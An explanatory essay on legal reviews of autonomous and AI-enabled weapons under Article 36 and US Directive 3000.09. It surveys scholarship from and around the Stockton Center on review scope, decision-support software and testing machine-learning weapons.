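# Legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons in the scholarship of the Stockton Center for International Law

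## The duty to review new weapons and how the United States carries it out

A weapons review is a state's formal check of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Government lawyers carry it out, ideally before the armed forces have spent much money on the weapon and at the latest before they use it. The best-known source of the duty is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A new rifle round is fairly simple to review because the lawyer can use ballistics tests to assess what the bullet does to a body. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. To review one, the lawyer must also judge in advance how the software will behave in places where nobody has tested it.

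Much of the legal argument about how to conduct these reviews has come from the Stockton Center for International Law, a research centre at the U.S. Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, or appeared in its journal, *International Law Studies* (ILS). The Center's staff wrote some of this work, and outside scholars and military lawyers wrote other pieces published in ILS. Some replies and comparisons appeared elsewhere. These distinctions matter because the Center has no official view of its own.

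### The words of Article 36

Article 36 applies when a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. It also covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

The opening terms of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, "study, development, acquisition or adoption," cover a weapon from early research until troops receive it. A state that designs its own weapons must therefore begin its legal review before there is a prototype, and review the weapon again as the design firms up. Starting early also has a practical benefit, because engineers can change a drawing cheaply but can hardly change a finished missile. A state that buys from abroad skips the early stages, but it cannot simply rely on the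 seller's review, because the seller may have joined different treaties.

A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state, so a thirty-year-old missile bought second-hand still counts. Altering an existing weapon enough can also make it new, but this standard is much harder to apply to software than to hardware.

A "weapon" is the thing that does the harm. "Means" of warfare is broader and includes equipment used to deliver the harm, such as a launcher or an aircraft, while a "method" is a way of fighting. The distinction matters for AI-enabled systems because they include software that advises people on targets without attacking anything itself. Such software is not obviously a weapon, so a reviewer who wants to examine it has a better argument for classifying it as a "means" or "method".

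The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions. A state cannot field a weapon if the law forbids every use of it, but often the law forbids only some uses. For instance, states that have joined the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons may not drop firebombs on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, but they may drop them elsewhere, so a reviewer can approve the bomb with that restriction. The drafters of Article 36 recorded that they had normal or expected use in mind. They did not expect a state to foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

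Because the review covers "any other rule" that binds the state, reviewers in different states can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has to reject a cluster bomb. The United States has not joined that convention, so its lawyers would test the bomb against the general rules instead.

Those general rules belong to the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), which includes weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law makes some weapons unlawful by their nature, whoever fires them. It now bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific target. The usual example is Germany's V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which crews could aim at London but not at a particular target within it. Targeting law governs each attack and requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian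 harm and take precautions. An accurate guided bomb complies with weapons law, but a pilot who drops it on one sentry in a crowded market breaks targeting law. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapons review has to cover targeting law, and the answer matters a great deal for autonomous weapons.

Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure, require states to publish their reviews or create an international body to check that they conduct them, so state practice is hard to observe.

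### States outside the Protocol

The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, and neither have India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan or Turkey. Article 36 could still bind these states as customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

In *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, which ILS published in volume 94 (2018), Natalia Jevglevskaja, an outside scholar, examined whether the duty is part of customary law. Other writers had already asserted that it was, but Jevglevskaja objected that they had not gone through the evidence. For Article 36 as written to be custom, states would have to review new weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition, and do so out of legal obligation. This practice would have to be "extensive and virtually uniform", the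 standard that the International Court of Justice set in 1969. Jevglevskaja found no evidence of such practice. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a handful are known to carry out Article 36 at all. Jevglevskaja also considered a weaker rule, which would only require states to review a weapon at some point before fielding it, and concluded that neither practice nor *opinio juris* supported it.

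The best reply is that some weapons bans, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons, bind every state. A government cannot reliably obey that ban without checking whether its new weapons are indiscriminate, so a duty to check seems to come with the duty to obey. The International Committee of the Red Cross reasoned this way in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews. The date of the American requirement also gives the argument some support. In a reply to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Department of Defense (2017) traced the requirement to an instruction of October 1974. States adopted the Protocol almost three years later, so the United States cannot have introduced reviews merely to carry out the treaty. The International Court of Justice also gives particular weight to the practice of states that a rule specially affects. Few states design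 advanced weapons, and if most of those few review them, the silence of the others counts for less.

This is a respectable argument, but it doesn't establish a customary duty equivalent to Article 36. The bans imply that a careful state would check its weapons somehow, but not that it must conduct a formal legal review or at what stage, and a customary rule would need to specify both. The American record is also weaker evidence than its age suggests. The Department of Defense told SIPRI that it conducts reviews as a matter of policy, and that this policy doesn't specifically require review of new methods of warfare, which Article 36 plainly covers. A practice that is narrower than Article 36 and described as policy is weak evidence that the United States considers itself legally bound. Jevglevskaja seems right about the formal duty, though the question matters less than one might expect,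 because a state that uses an indiscriminate weapon breaks the law whether or not its lawyers reviewed the weapon first.

### Legal review in the Pentagon

American weapons reviews go back at least to the First World War, when the Army's Judge Advocate General's office advised that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. According to an Army history that the Department of Defense quoted to SIPRI, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

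The modern requirement is in Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's general policy on acquiring weapons. The 2003 version, current when the Department replied to SIPRI, required an authorised attorney to review the "intended acquisition of weapons or weapons systems" and required the acquisition to be consistent with domestic law, treaties, customary international law and the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2020, and its policy on autonomous weapons still relies on the directive for legal reviews.

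No single board does the reviewing. Each service has its own regulation, and the Department's account to SIPRI shows how much they vary:

- In the Army, the Judge Advocate General reviews all weapons that the service is to acquire.
- The Navy's Judge Advocate General reviews all potential weapons "during the program decision process", and a separate office certifies that the system complies with arms control agreements.
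- The Air Force's Judge Advocate General may delegate the job to a directorate for operations and international law. Modified weapons and cyber capabilities need a review as well as new ones. For weapons inside highly classified "special access" programmes, the Air Force's General Counsel takes over.

Some of these rules have changed since 2017. The Army replaced its 1979 regulation in September 2019. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*, the new regulation extends to cyber weapons and to "intended development" as well as procurement.

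The Department's Law of War Manual, its reference work for military lawyers, lists three questions for the reviewer: whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the answer to all three is no, the reviewer looks for legal restrictions on that type of weapon and compares them with how the forces plan to use it. These are mostly questions of weapons law.

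The American duty to review also begins later than the one in Article 36. It applies at "intended acquisition", which comes some way after the "study" stage in Article 36, although a service may choose to ask its lawyers sooner. The Department of Defense describes the lawyers as supporting a much larger acquisition effort that other people lead.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

In addition to the legal review, autonomous weapons go through a "senior review", which is a policy approval. The Department of Defense created the senior review in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and rewrote the directive in January 2023.

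Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a covered weapon before formal development. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the point at which the Pentagon commits to engineering the system for production. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, and the definition expressly includes prototypes, so a prototype also needs the second approval before troops use it in operations.

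At the first approval, officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator. They also check that the programme has a plan for testing. At the second approval, they look for test results and a monitoring regime that will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs or use. A preliminary legal review must be complete before the first approval and a full one before the second, both in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel.

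The Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase about human judgment requires a person to consider the conditions the weapon will meet and choose to send it. The weapon may then act without human control.

Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
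- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage only materiel (objects, not people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

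A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches falls into the second group. A drone that searches for enemy tanks is harder to classify. Under the glossary, it is semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a "specific target group". A model of tank does not, so if the operator selects only a model and the drone finds and attacks tanks of that model by itself, it needs both approvals. The third exemption was new in 2023.

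Weapons exempt from senior review still need legal review, because the directive separately requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems are among the things the directive does not cover at all.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials involved asks. The 2012 waiver clause let the deputy secretary waive everything except the legal review, but the Department of Defense left that exception out in 2023. Read alone, the new clause would let a weapon reach the field without senior officials having verified that a legal review exists. It probably does not remove the duty to hold one, because that duty also appears in another part of the directive, which the waiver clause does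 not mention, and in Directive 5000.01. But lawyers must now infer what the 2012 clause stated explicitly, which is worse in an emergency.

Otherwise, the 2023 rewrite changed less than its length suggests. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news report, described the core of the policy as unchanged. Officials and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, valued the new flowchart and the new working group that advises programmes on whether they need a review. They saw no major new limits on development.

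Outsiders cannot tell how often the Pentagon has used the senior review or how demanding it is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to tell civil society groups whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described the same refusal later that year as close to a standing practice. Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and, under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, notify Congress of any waiver.

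### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gives the "Secretary of War" (a title the secretary of defense has also used since September 2025) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It does not specify which provisions should change. Its general policy has two aims that are in tension, "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and having systems that are reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum does not mention the legal review of weapons.

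Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace. In a letter dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had analysed how changes might increase the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

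Others were more concerned with the directive's scope. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that people still take "autonomous weapon system" to mean a drone or a munition, although the lethal decision may be made in the software that assigns targets to many drones. They would extend the definition to any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator, which would send many more systems to senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured a more modest update.

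The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but whether the Pentagon met it is unconfirmed. In August, the Pentagon General Counsel's public list, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, still showed the January 2023 text, which remains the latest confirmed version. Under the 30-day rule, the defense committees should hear of a replacement soon after the Pentagon issues it, though the public might have to wait longer.

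Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over some of this process. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft would write the directive's review process into statute. The draft would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The same article noted that the testing office that would judge whether these weapons work as expected faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

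A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass a common text and the president signs it, and it is unconfirmed whether these sections have survived that process. If enacted, they would matter most for the yearly revisions of Directive 3000.09 the White House has ordered. The Pentagon could still reword the directive, but it could no longer abolish the senior review by itself.

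## What a reviewer must decide about an autonomous weapon

Lawyers disagree about how much law an Article 36 review must cover. On a narrow view, the reviewer tests the weapon against weapons law and leaves targeting law to the commander who orders each attack. On a wide view, the reviewer must also test a weapon that selects its own targets against targeting law, because selecting targets is part of what that law regulates.

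### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Two articles from 2013 set out the narrow view. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013) replied to *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report from November 2012 that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013) expanded the reply. Michael Schmitt chaired the International Law Department at the Naval War College, where Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lieutenant colonel, was a military professor. Both articles appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal* rather than ILS, and both included a statement that the views were the authors' own.

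Schmitt starts from the distinction between weapons law and targeting law. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even if the only target is an enemy army. Legal reviews deal with the weapon itself. Schmitt thought Human Rights Watch had conflated the two bodies of law.

The reviewer must next decide whether autonomy makes a weapon unlawful in itself. Weapons law prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury, but autonomy affects how a weapon chooses its target, not how it injures people. If an autonomous aircraft carried a bomb whose fragments surgeons would struggle to find, the combination would be unlawful, but only because of the bomb. Weapons law also prohibits weapons with uncontrollable effects, such as a contagion that spreads beyond the soldiers it first infects. Autonomy doesn't make a weapon's effects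 uncontrollable either, unless the weapon carries something like malware that is likely to spread into civilian networks.

Finally, a reviewer must decide whether the weapon breaks the ban on weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. For Schmitt, a weapon breaks this ban only if, given its intended use, forces could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. The missile itself was lawful because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may still be lawful, since a commander could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

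If these arguments are right, a general ban would outlaw weapons that have lawful uses. Schmitt and Thurnher called such a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They also argued that it might lead to more civilian deaths if some autonomous weapons proved less harmful than the alternatives. Schmitt cited the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as evidence that people make poor safeguards. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

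Their other objection, that a ban was premature because no such weapon had "left the drawing board", no longer holds. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as "not just systems of tomorrow, but of yesterday and today". It counts many loitering munitions among them and notes the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the Russo-Ukrainian war. The legal argument, however, did not depend on the weapons being hypothetical.

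Even a reviewer who takes Schmitt's narrow view must assess the weapon "given its intended use," and so has to know where the forces plan to use it and how well it can identify targets there. Schmitt gave the example of an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities, where civilians and fighters mix. If it cannot tell them apart, it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon without that ability, planned for places without civilians, must at least be unable to stray out of them, whether because its range is short or because an operator has programmed its limits.

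### Autonomy in small steps

The following year, ILS published a related argument by three outsiders, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014). They agreed that existing law could govern autonomous weapons, but gave more attention to how states should adapt it. Kenneth Anderson was a law professor at American University, and Matthew Waxman was one at Columbia. Daniel Reisner, then in private practice, had headed the Israeli military's International Law Department.

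Anderson and colleagues expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. A robot might start by spotting enemy weapons and alerting an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version might fire unless the operator vetoes the attack, and the next might fire by itself and ask permission only when expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. An army that owns a weapon with a human veto can probably reprogram it to work without one. Even with the veto, a badly trained supervisor may not be much of a check. Anderson and colleagues therefore thought states could easily evade a ban, since an outsider could hardly tell these weapons apart.

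For a reviewer, this means that the label "autonomous" settles very little. The same hardware may have several modes, and Anderson and colleagues expected reviews to take account of the many ways in which soldiers and machine might share the work. They proposed regulation in three tiers, which should advance in parallel:

- Internationally, states would eventually agree an instrument, perhaps a treaty protocol or a manual like the one experts had written on cyber warfare. It would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that states must review them. It could also say what commanders have to know before using one, or require every weapon to have an override.
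- Nationally, each state would make its own rules on the same subjects and publish at least its general policy, as the Pentagon had done with Directive 3000.09.
- Among the people who build and use the weapons, companies would need guidance on what to develop, while armed forces would work out operating procedures and rules of engagement. The two would design tests together.

The duty to review weapons belongs to the top tier, and the daily work of reviewing them belongs to the bottom tier. Anderson and colleagues wanted lawyers to work with engineers from the beginning, so that legal limits would become design requirements that testers could measure. The duty has a less certain legal basis. Anderson and colleagues described review as a requirement of customary law but conceded that neither the United States nor Israel seemed to have taken an official view on the customary status of each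 part of Article 36. Jevglevskaja later disputed that customary law requires review.

Work on an international instrument for autonomous weapons has been slow. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the UN expert group on these weapons has been working since 2023 from a "rolling text" that collects points of agreement. The version of 12 May 2025 was still a draft meant to prepare for a binding instrument.

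### When the weapon does part of the targeting

In ILS volume 97 (2021), two outside scholars, Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi, argued that a review of an AI-enabled system used in targeting must assess whether the system complies with targeting law. A reviewer can leave that law out of the review of a rifle because a soldier applies it when deciding whom to shoot. If software identifies or selects the target, some of those decisions are made in software. Copeland's book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Brill, 2025) similarly proposed that reviewers examine whichever targeting rules apply to the weapon's autonomous functions.

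A computer cannot apply a phrase such as "excessive" harm until somebody has expressed it as technical parameters. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes this as converting qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. The engineer who chooses the number is interpreting the law, perhaps without realising it, and a lawyer who reads only the finished legal file will miss that choice. Vestner and Rossi go further and say that the legal and technical assessments merge into one. In practice, the lawyer would need engineers and testers in the review, as well as operators who can describe how they will use the weapon.

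It also changes when the review has to begin. Designers settle many of these parameters early, so a lawyer who first sees the weapon shortly before fielding may find them expensive to change. Directive 3000.09 partly suits the wide view, because weapons that need senior review get an early legal review. But the Law of War Manual still directs reviewers mainly to weapons law.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that targeting law binds the commander in each attack and that no reviewer can apply it years ahead. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage of a particular strike and on who is nearby that day. Anderson and colleagues held the commander responsible for an operation, including the choice of weapons. They argued that in many cases people would do much of the legal analysis when deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon.

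The reply is correct about individual attacks, but it assumes the commander knows what the weapon will do after launch. Suppose an autonomous drone can recognise enemy tanks almost perfectly but cannot estimate harm to bystanders, and it finds a tank parked beside a school. On the narrow view, the drone can pass review because it attacks only military targets, though a commander who sends it into a town may break targeting law. On the wide view, the reviewer must establish beforehand who or what will weigh the harm to the school. If no person or system will do so, the reviewer should confine the drone to places without civilians or require an operator's approval before it fires.

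The wide view seems better, at least for a weapon that chooses among targets once its operator can no longer see them. The commander still decides whether to launch, but can only decide well if someone has already found out what the weapon cannot do.

### Turning a rule into capabilities

Bill Boothby's *AI Warfare and the Law*, which fills all of ILS volume 104 (2025), offered a method for finding that out. Boothby, another outsider, is a retired air commodore who was deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services until 2011. He explained on a Duke University blog that he took the rules of weapons law and targeting law one at a time and broke each into the capabilities an AI system would need to comply with it.

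Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. In slides about the book, Boothby asked whether an AI system will distinguish combatants from civilians and from people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for instance through surrender), whether it recognises doubt, and whether it will apply the doubt rule. A system could do any one of these things without doing the others.

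The most familiar capability is telling fighters from civilians. The system has to distinguish a fighter with a rocket launcher from a journalist with a video camera, using the sensors it will actually carry.

A system may fail to recognise doubt because it can assign high confidence to a wrong classification. An image classifier, for example, may give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the scores match how often the system is right. Even if they do, when a system gives each of a hundred people a 95 percent score for being a combatant, about five of them are not combatants.

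Applying the rule then requires a threshold for doubt, but the law does not set a numerical one. Some doubt is always present in war. Schmitt placed the legal limit at the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. A reasonable attacker considers the value of the target, the danger to friendly forces and the chance of another opportunity later. The degree of doubt acceptable in an attack on a rocket crew about to fire may be far too high for an attack on a man standing in a doorway. Schmitt, who opposed a ban, acknowledged that a standard based on human reasonableness is hard to translate for a machine.

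A designer could avoid part of the difficulty by setting one strict threshold for every case. This is more practical for an unmanned weapon than for a soldier, because the weapon can wait without risking a life on board. The weapon would not attack some lawful targets, which the doubt rule permits. The reviewer would still have to check that the system holds fire, or refers the decision to a person, whenever its confidence falls below the threshold. On this point, Boothby distinguished evidence that a weapon can perform as intended from evidence that it will do so.

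Other rules are harder for a system to apply. An object can become a military target because of how the enemy intends to use it, so a system that selects such targets would have to assess the enemy's plans. An object's location can also make it a target, and Boothby suggested that people might give the system this information before the mission. In his slide on weapons law, he asks whether targeting law can be applied "e.g. by operator", so the software need not provide every capability a rule requires. A reviewer can accept a weapon that is poor at assessing proportionality if a person will make that assessment.

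Boothby also disputed the narrow view's reliance on the commander. He argued that it oversimplifies to say the commander is always responsible, because designers, manufacturers, buyers, testers and legal reviewers have duties of their own. He did not claim to have identified every capability that the law requires, and he invited corrections. Van Coller (2025), in *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby* (*South African Yearbook of International Law*), judged the framework practical, but written mainly from a NATO perspective and difficult for readers new to the field.

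### Software that only recommends targets

Decision-support software is a hard case for both views because it does not carry out attacks itself. A typical system might sort through drone footage and intercepted calls, then give an officer a ranked list of people or buildings to strike.

On the narrow view, there may be nothing to review, because the officer chooses the target and an ordinary bomb does the damage. In ILS volume 95 (2019), Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt concluded that computer code is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, although an operation that uses it may be a method. If malicious code falls outside those categories, a list of suggested targets is even less likely to be a weapon. American policy would leave a gap here, since it does not specifically require review of new methods. However, Schmitt and Thurnher defined a weapon system in 2013 as a weapon and "the items associated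 with its employment", and a lawyer could plausibly include targeting software among those items.

On the wide view, the software's role in an attack is what matters. If an officer has only twenty seconds to check a mistaken recommendation, it can kill the same family as a mistaken autonomous drone. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) uses an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof that shows how little the last person involved in an attack may know. An F-16 pilot in bad weather cannot see the target and has not studied the intelligence behind it, so the pilot trusts the officers who approved the strike and the computer that suggests when to release the bomb. Ekelhof used the example to show that militaries already distribute control over an attack among many people. If software now supplies the judgment that the pilot trusts, a review limited to the aircraft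 and the bomb will not cover that software.

Recent writing outside ILS increasingly favours reviewing such software, but there is no agreement on how far reviews should extend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, separates the question of what states must review from who must do it and when. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the legal criteria for cyber weapons to help decide which AI-enabled tools deserve scrutiny. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* goes further and proposes legal safeguards throughout the life of decision-support systems, with formal reviews as only one part.

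A military cannot review every program an officer might consult, so it needs some limit. A sensible one would be to review only software that proposes or ranks particular targets, or estimates the civilian harm from striking them. This would exclude weather forecasts, even though planners rely on them. For software that does need review, the reviewer should examine the algorithm and, just as closely, how much time the officer has, whether the screen shows the evidence behind a recommendation, and whether anyone ever rejects one.

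### Whether a person must judge each attack

This leaves open whether a reviewer could approve a weapon that makes the whole targeting decision by itself. Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argued in two ILS articles that existing law does not rule out such a weapon. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), he surveyed states' statements in UN talks and found no consensus that a human must select and engage targets. He concluded from this that no such rule existed. Greece and Germany supported some degree of human control. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

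In the other article, Jensen examined Article 57, the Protocol's rule on precautions in attack. It requires attackers to verify targets, choose means that reduce civilian harm, refrain from disproportionate attacks and call off an attack that becomes unlawful. Jensen read these duties as requiring an analysis, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Jensen took this to include commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle, so people would remain accountable.

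Jensen and Schmitt both reject a ban, but they expect very different things from a review. Jensen expects it to ensure that the weapon can itself apply distinction, proportionality and the other precautions. Removing the human from the attack therefore makes targeting law part of the review, and Jensen's conclusion depends on that review being "rigorous".

That dependence is also the weakest part of his argument. In a passage that Jensen quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that decision-support systems must be designed to enable combatants to make those judgments. Jensen can answer that the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the treaty. But proportionality has no agreed formula, and Anderson and colleagues compared weighing civilian harm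 against military advantage to comparing apples and oranges. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who pointed out that software would therefore have to learn from precise labels that the law, by design, almost cannot supply. Without right answers to test against, a reviewer cannot easily certify that a machine applies the rule, however good its sensors become.

Jensen's supporters could say that nobody certifies human commanders either, and that the fair comparison is with the soldiers who would otherwise do the job. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges objections to these weapons based on their lack of human qualities. Bo (2025), of the Asser Institute in The Hague, disputes the comparison itself, and with it the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. It also matters for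 proportionality that a commander can explain afterwards why an attack seemed justified, and others can judge whether the explanation was reasonable. A model's score gives them much less to examine. Jensen is probably right that states have not agreed on a rule requiring a human decision in every attack, and the lack of such a rule may do little harm over open ocean. In a town, however, the difficulty of certifying the machine is a good reason to keep a person making the judgment.

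A reviewer would need different evidence under Jensen's account than under the ICRC's position. If a drone is designed to circle the edge of a town and hunt for armoured vehicles, Jensen's account implies that the reviewer should demand proof that it can identify the vehicles, weigh the likely harm to civilians, choose the less dangerous of two equally useful targets and break off when the situation changes. If it can, no operator needs to approve a strike on this account. A reviewer who accepts the ICRC's position would ask what the operator will know at launch and how long that knowledge will stay true. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Over a town, an operator's judgment about who is in the street would be out of date long before nine hours had passed, so the reviewer would have to shorten the flight or require the operator's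 renewed approval before the drone fires.

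## Testing a weapon whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted

Whether a reviewer applies weapons law alone or targeting law as well, most of the facts come from tests. Testers can assess a rifle on a range by firing it at several distances, in heat and cold, with clean and worn barrels, and measuring where the rounds land. They don't have to try every distance, because they can estimate the results at 350 metres from those at 300 and 400. A guided missile can fail in more ways, but engineers designed its parts and wrote its rules, so they can usually trace a miss to a fin, a sensor or a line of code.

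A reviewer has much less to rely on with a learned model. Engineers give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit them. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the inputs it may receive. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take more than 10^24,000 forms. Most would look like static, but the rest include trucks at every angle and in every light. Test results are also a less reliable guide to similar cases, because a change that a person would barely notice can reverse the model's output.

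The model's reasoning is also opaque. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of a self-driving car from the chip maker NVIDIA that learned by observing human drivers, and whose engineers might be unable to say why it took a particular action. The Pentagon has funded research on systems that generate explanations of their decisions, but Hua objects that a simplified explanation can omit vital information and take too long to read in battle. Buchan worries that without a sound technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Suppose the enemy trucks in the training pictures always stood on sand. The model may have learned to recognise sand rather than trucks, and it would still score well on a desert test range.

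Conditions in use may also differ from those in the tests, sometimes because the enemy has changed them. A rifle stays accurate even if an enemy has studied it, but Buchan describes attackers altering a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* states that a reviewer must be able to foresee a capability's effects in normal or expected use. Few weapons that use machine learning would pass review if this required foreseeing their every action.

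### Reasonable predictability

Alan Schuller, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the Stockton Center's staff, proposed a standard that weapons using machine learning could meet. He argues that the law forbids people from giving a system such extensive authorities and capabilities that they cannot reasonably predict whether forces can use it lawfully. He published this argument outside ILS, first in *At the Crossroads of Control* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2017) and then in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019).

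Authorities are what the software may do, from following fixed rules to running a neural network that keeps learning in the field. Capabilities are physical and include the vehicle, its sensors, its weapons and how long it can loiter. Schuller considers the combination more important than the amount of either. The same recognition software might be acceptable in a gun fixed to a warship but unacceptable in a drone that can roam a populated coast for a day. A reviewer who distrusts the software can therefore ask for a shorter range or a smaller warhead instead of better code.

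Schuller also writes that people may never "functionally" delegate the decision to kill to a computer. He means that they must not delegate so much that they no longer reasonably control the decision, not that a person must approve each strike. Hua reads the 2017 article as saying that programming alone can provide lawful control, and that people need to predict only the behaviour that bears on legal compliance. This limit on what people must predict reconciles Schuller's rule with his view that unpredictable decisions are one of AI's military advantages. For example, a drone can take a route that nobody foresaw, as long as its operators can foresee what it will attack.

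Schuller argues that reviewers should judge a weapon by its effects and pay less attention to how it produces them. He reasons that a machine has no values for a lawyer to examine, and that an AI system cares no more about its assigned goal than a sewing machine cares about the clothes. Judging by effects also avoids rejecting a weapon that performs well merely because its programmers cannot explain it. This is a sensible test of whether a weapon is lawful but poor advice on what to investigate, because testers see effects only in the conditions they try. If they knew that a model might be responding to sand instead of the trucks parked on it, they would be more likely to test it with trucks on grass.

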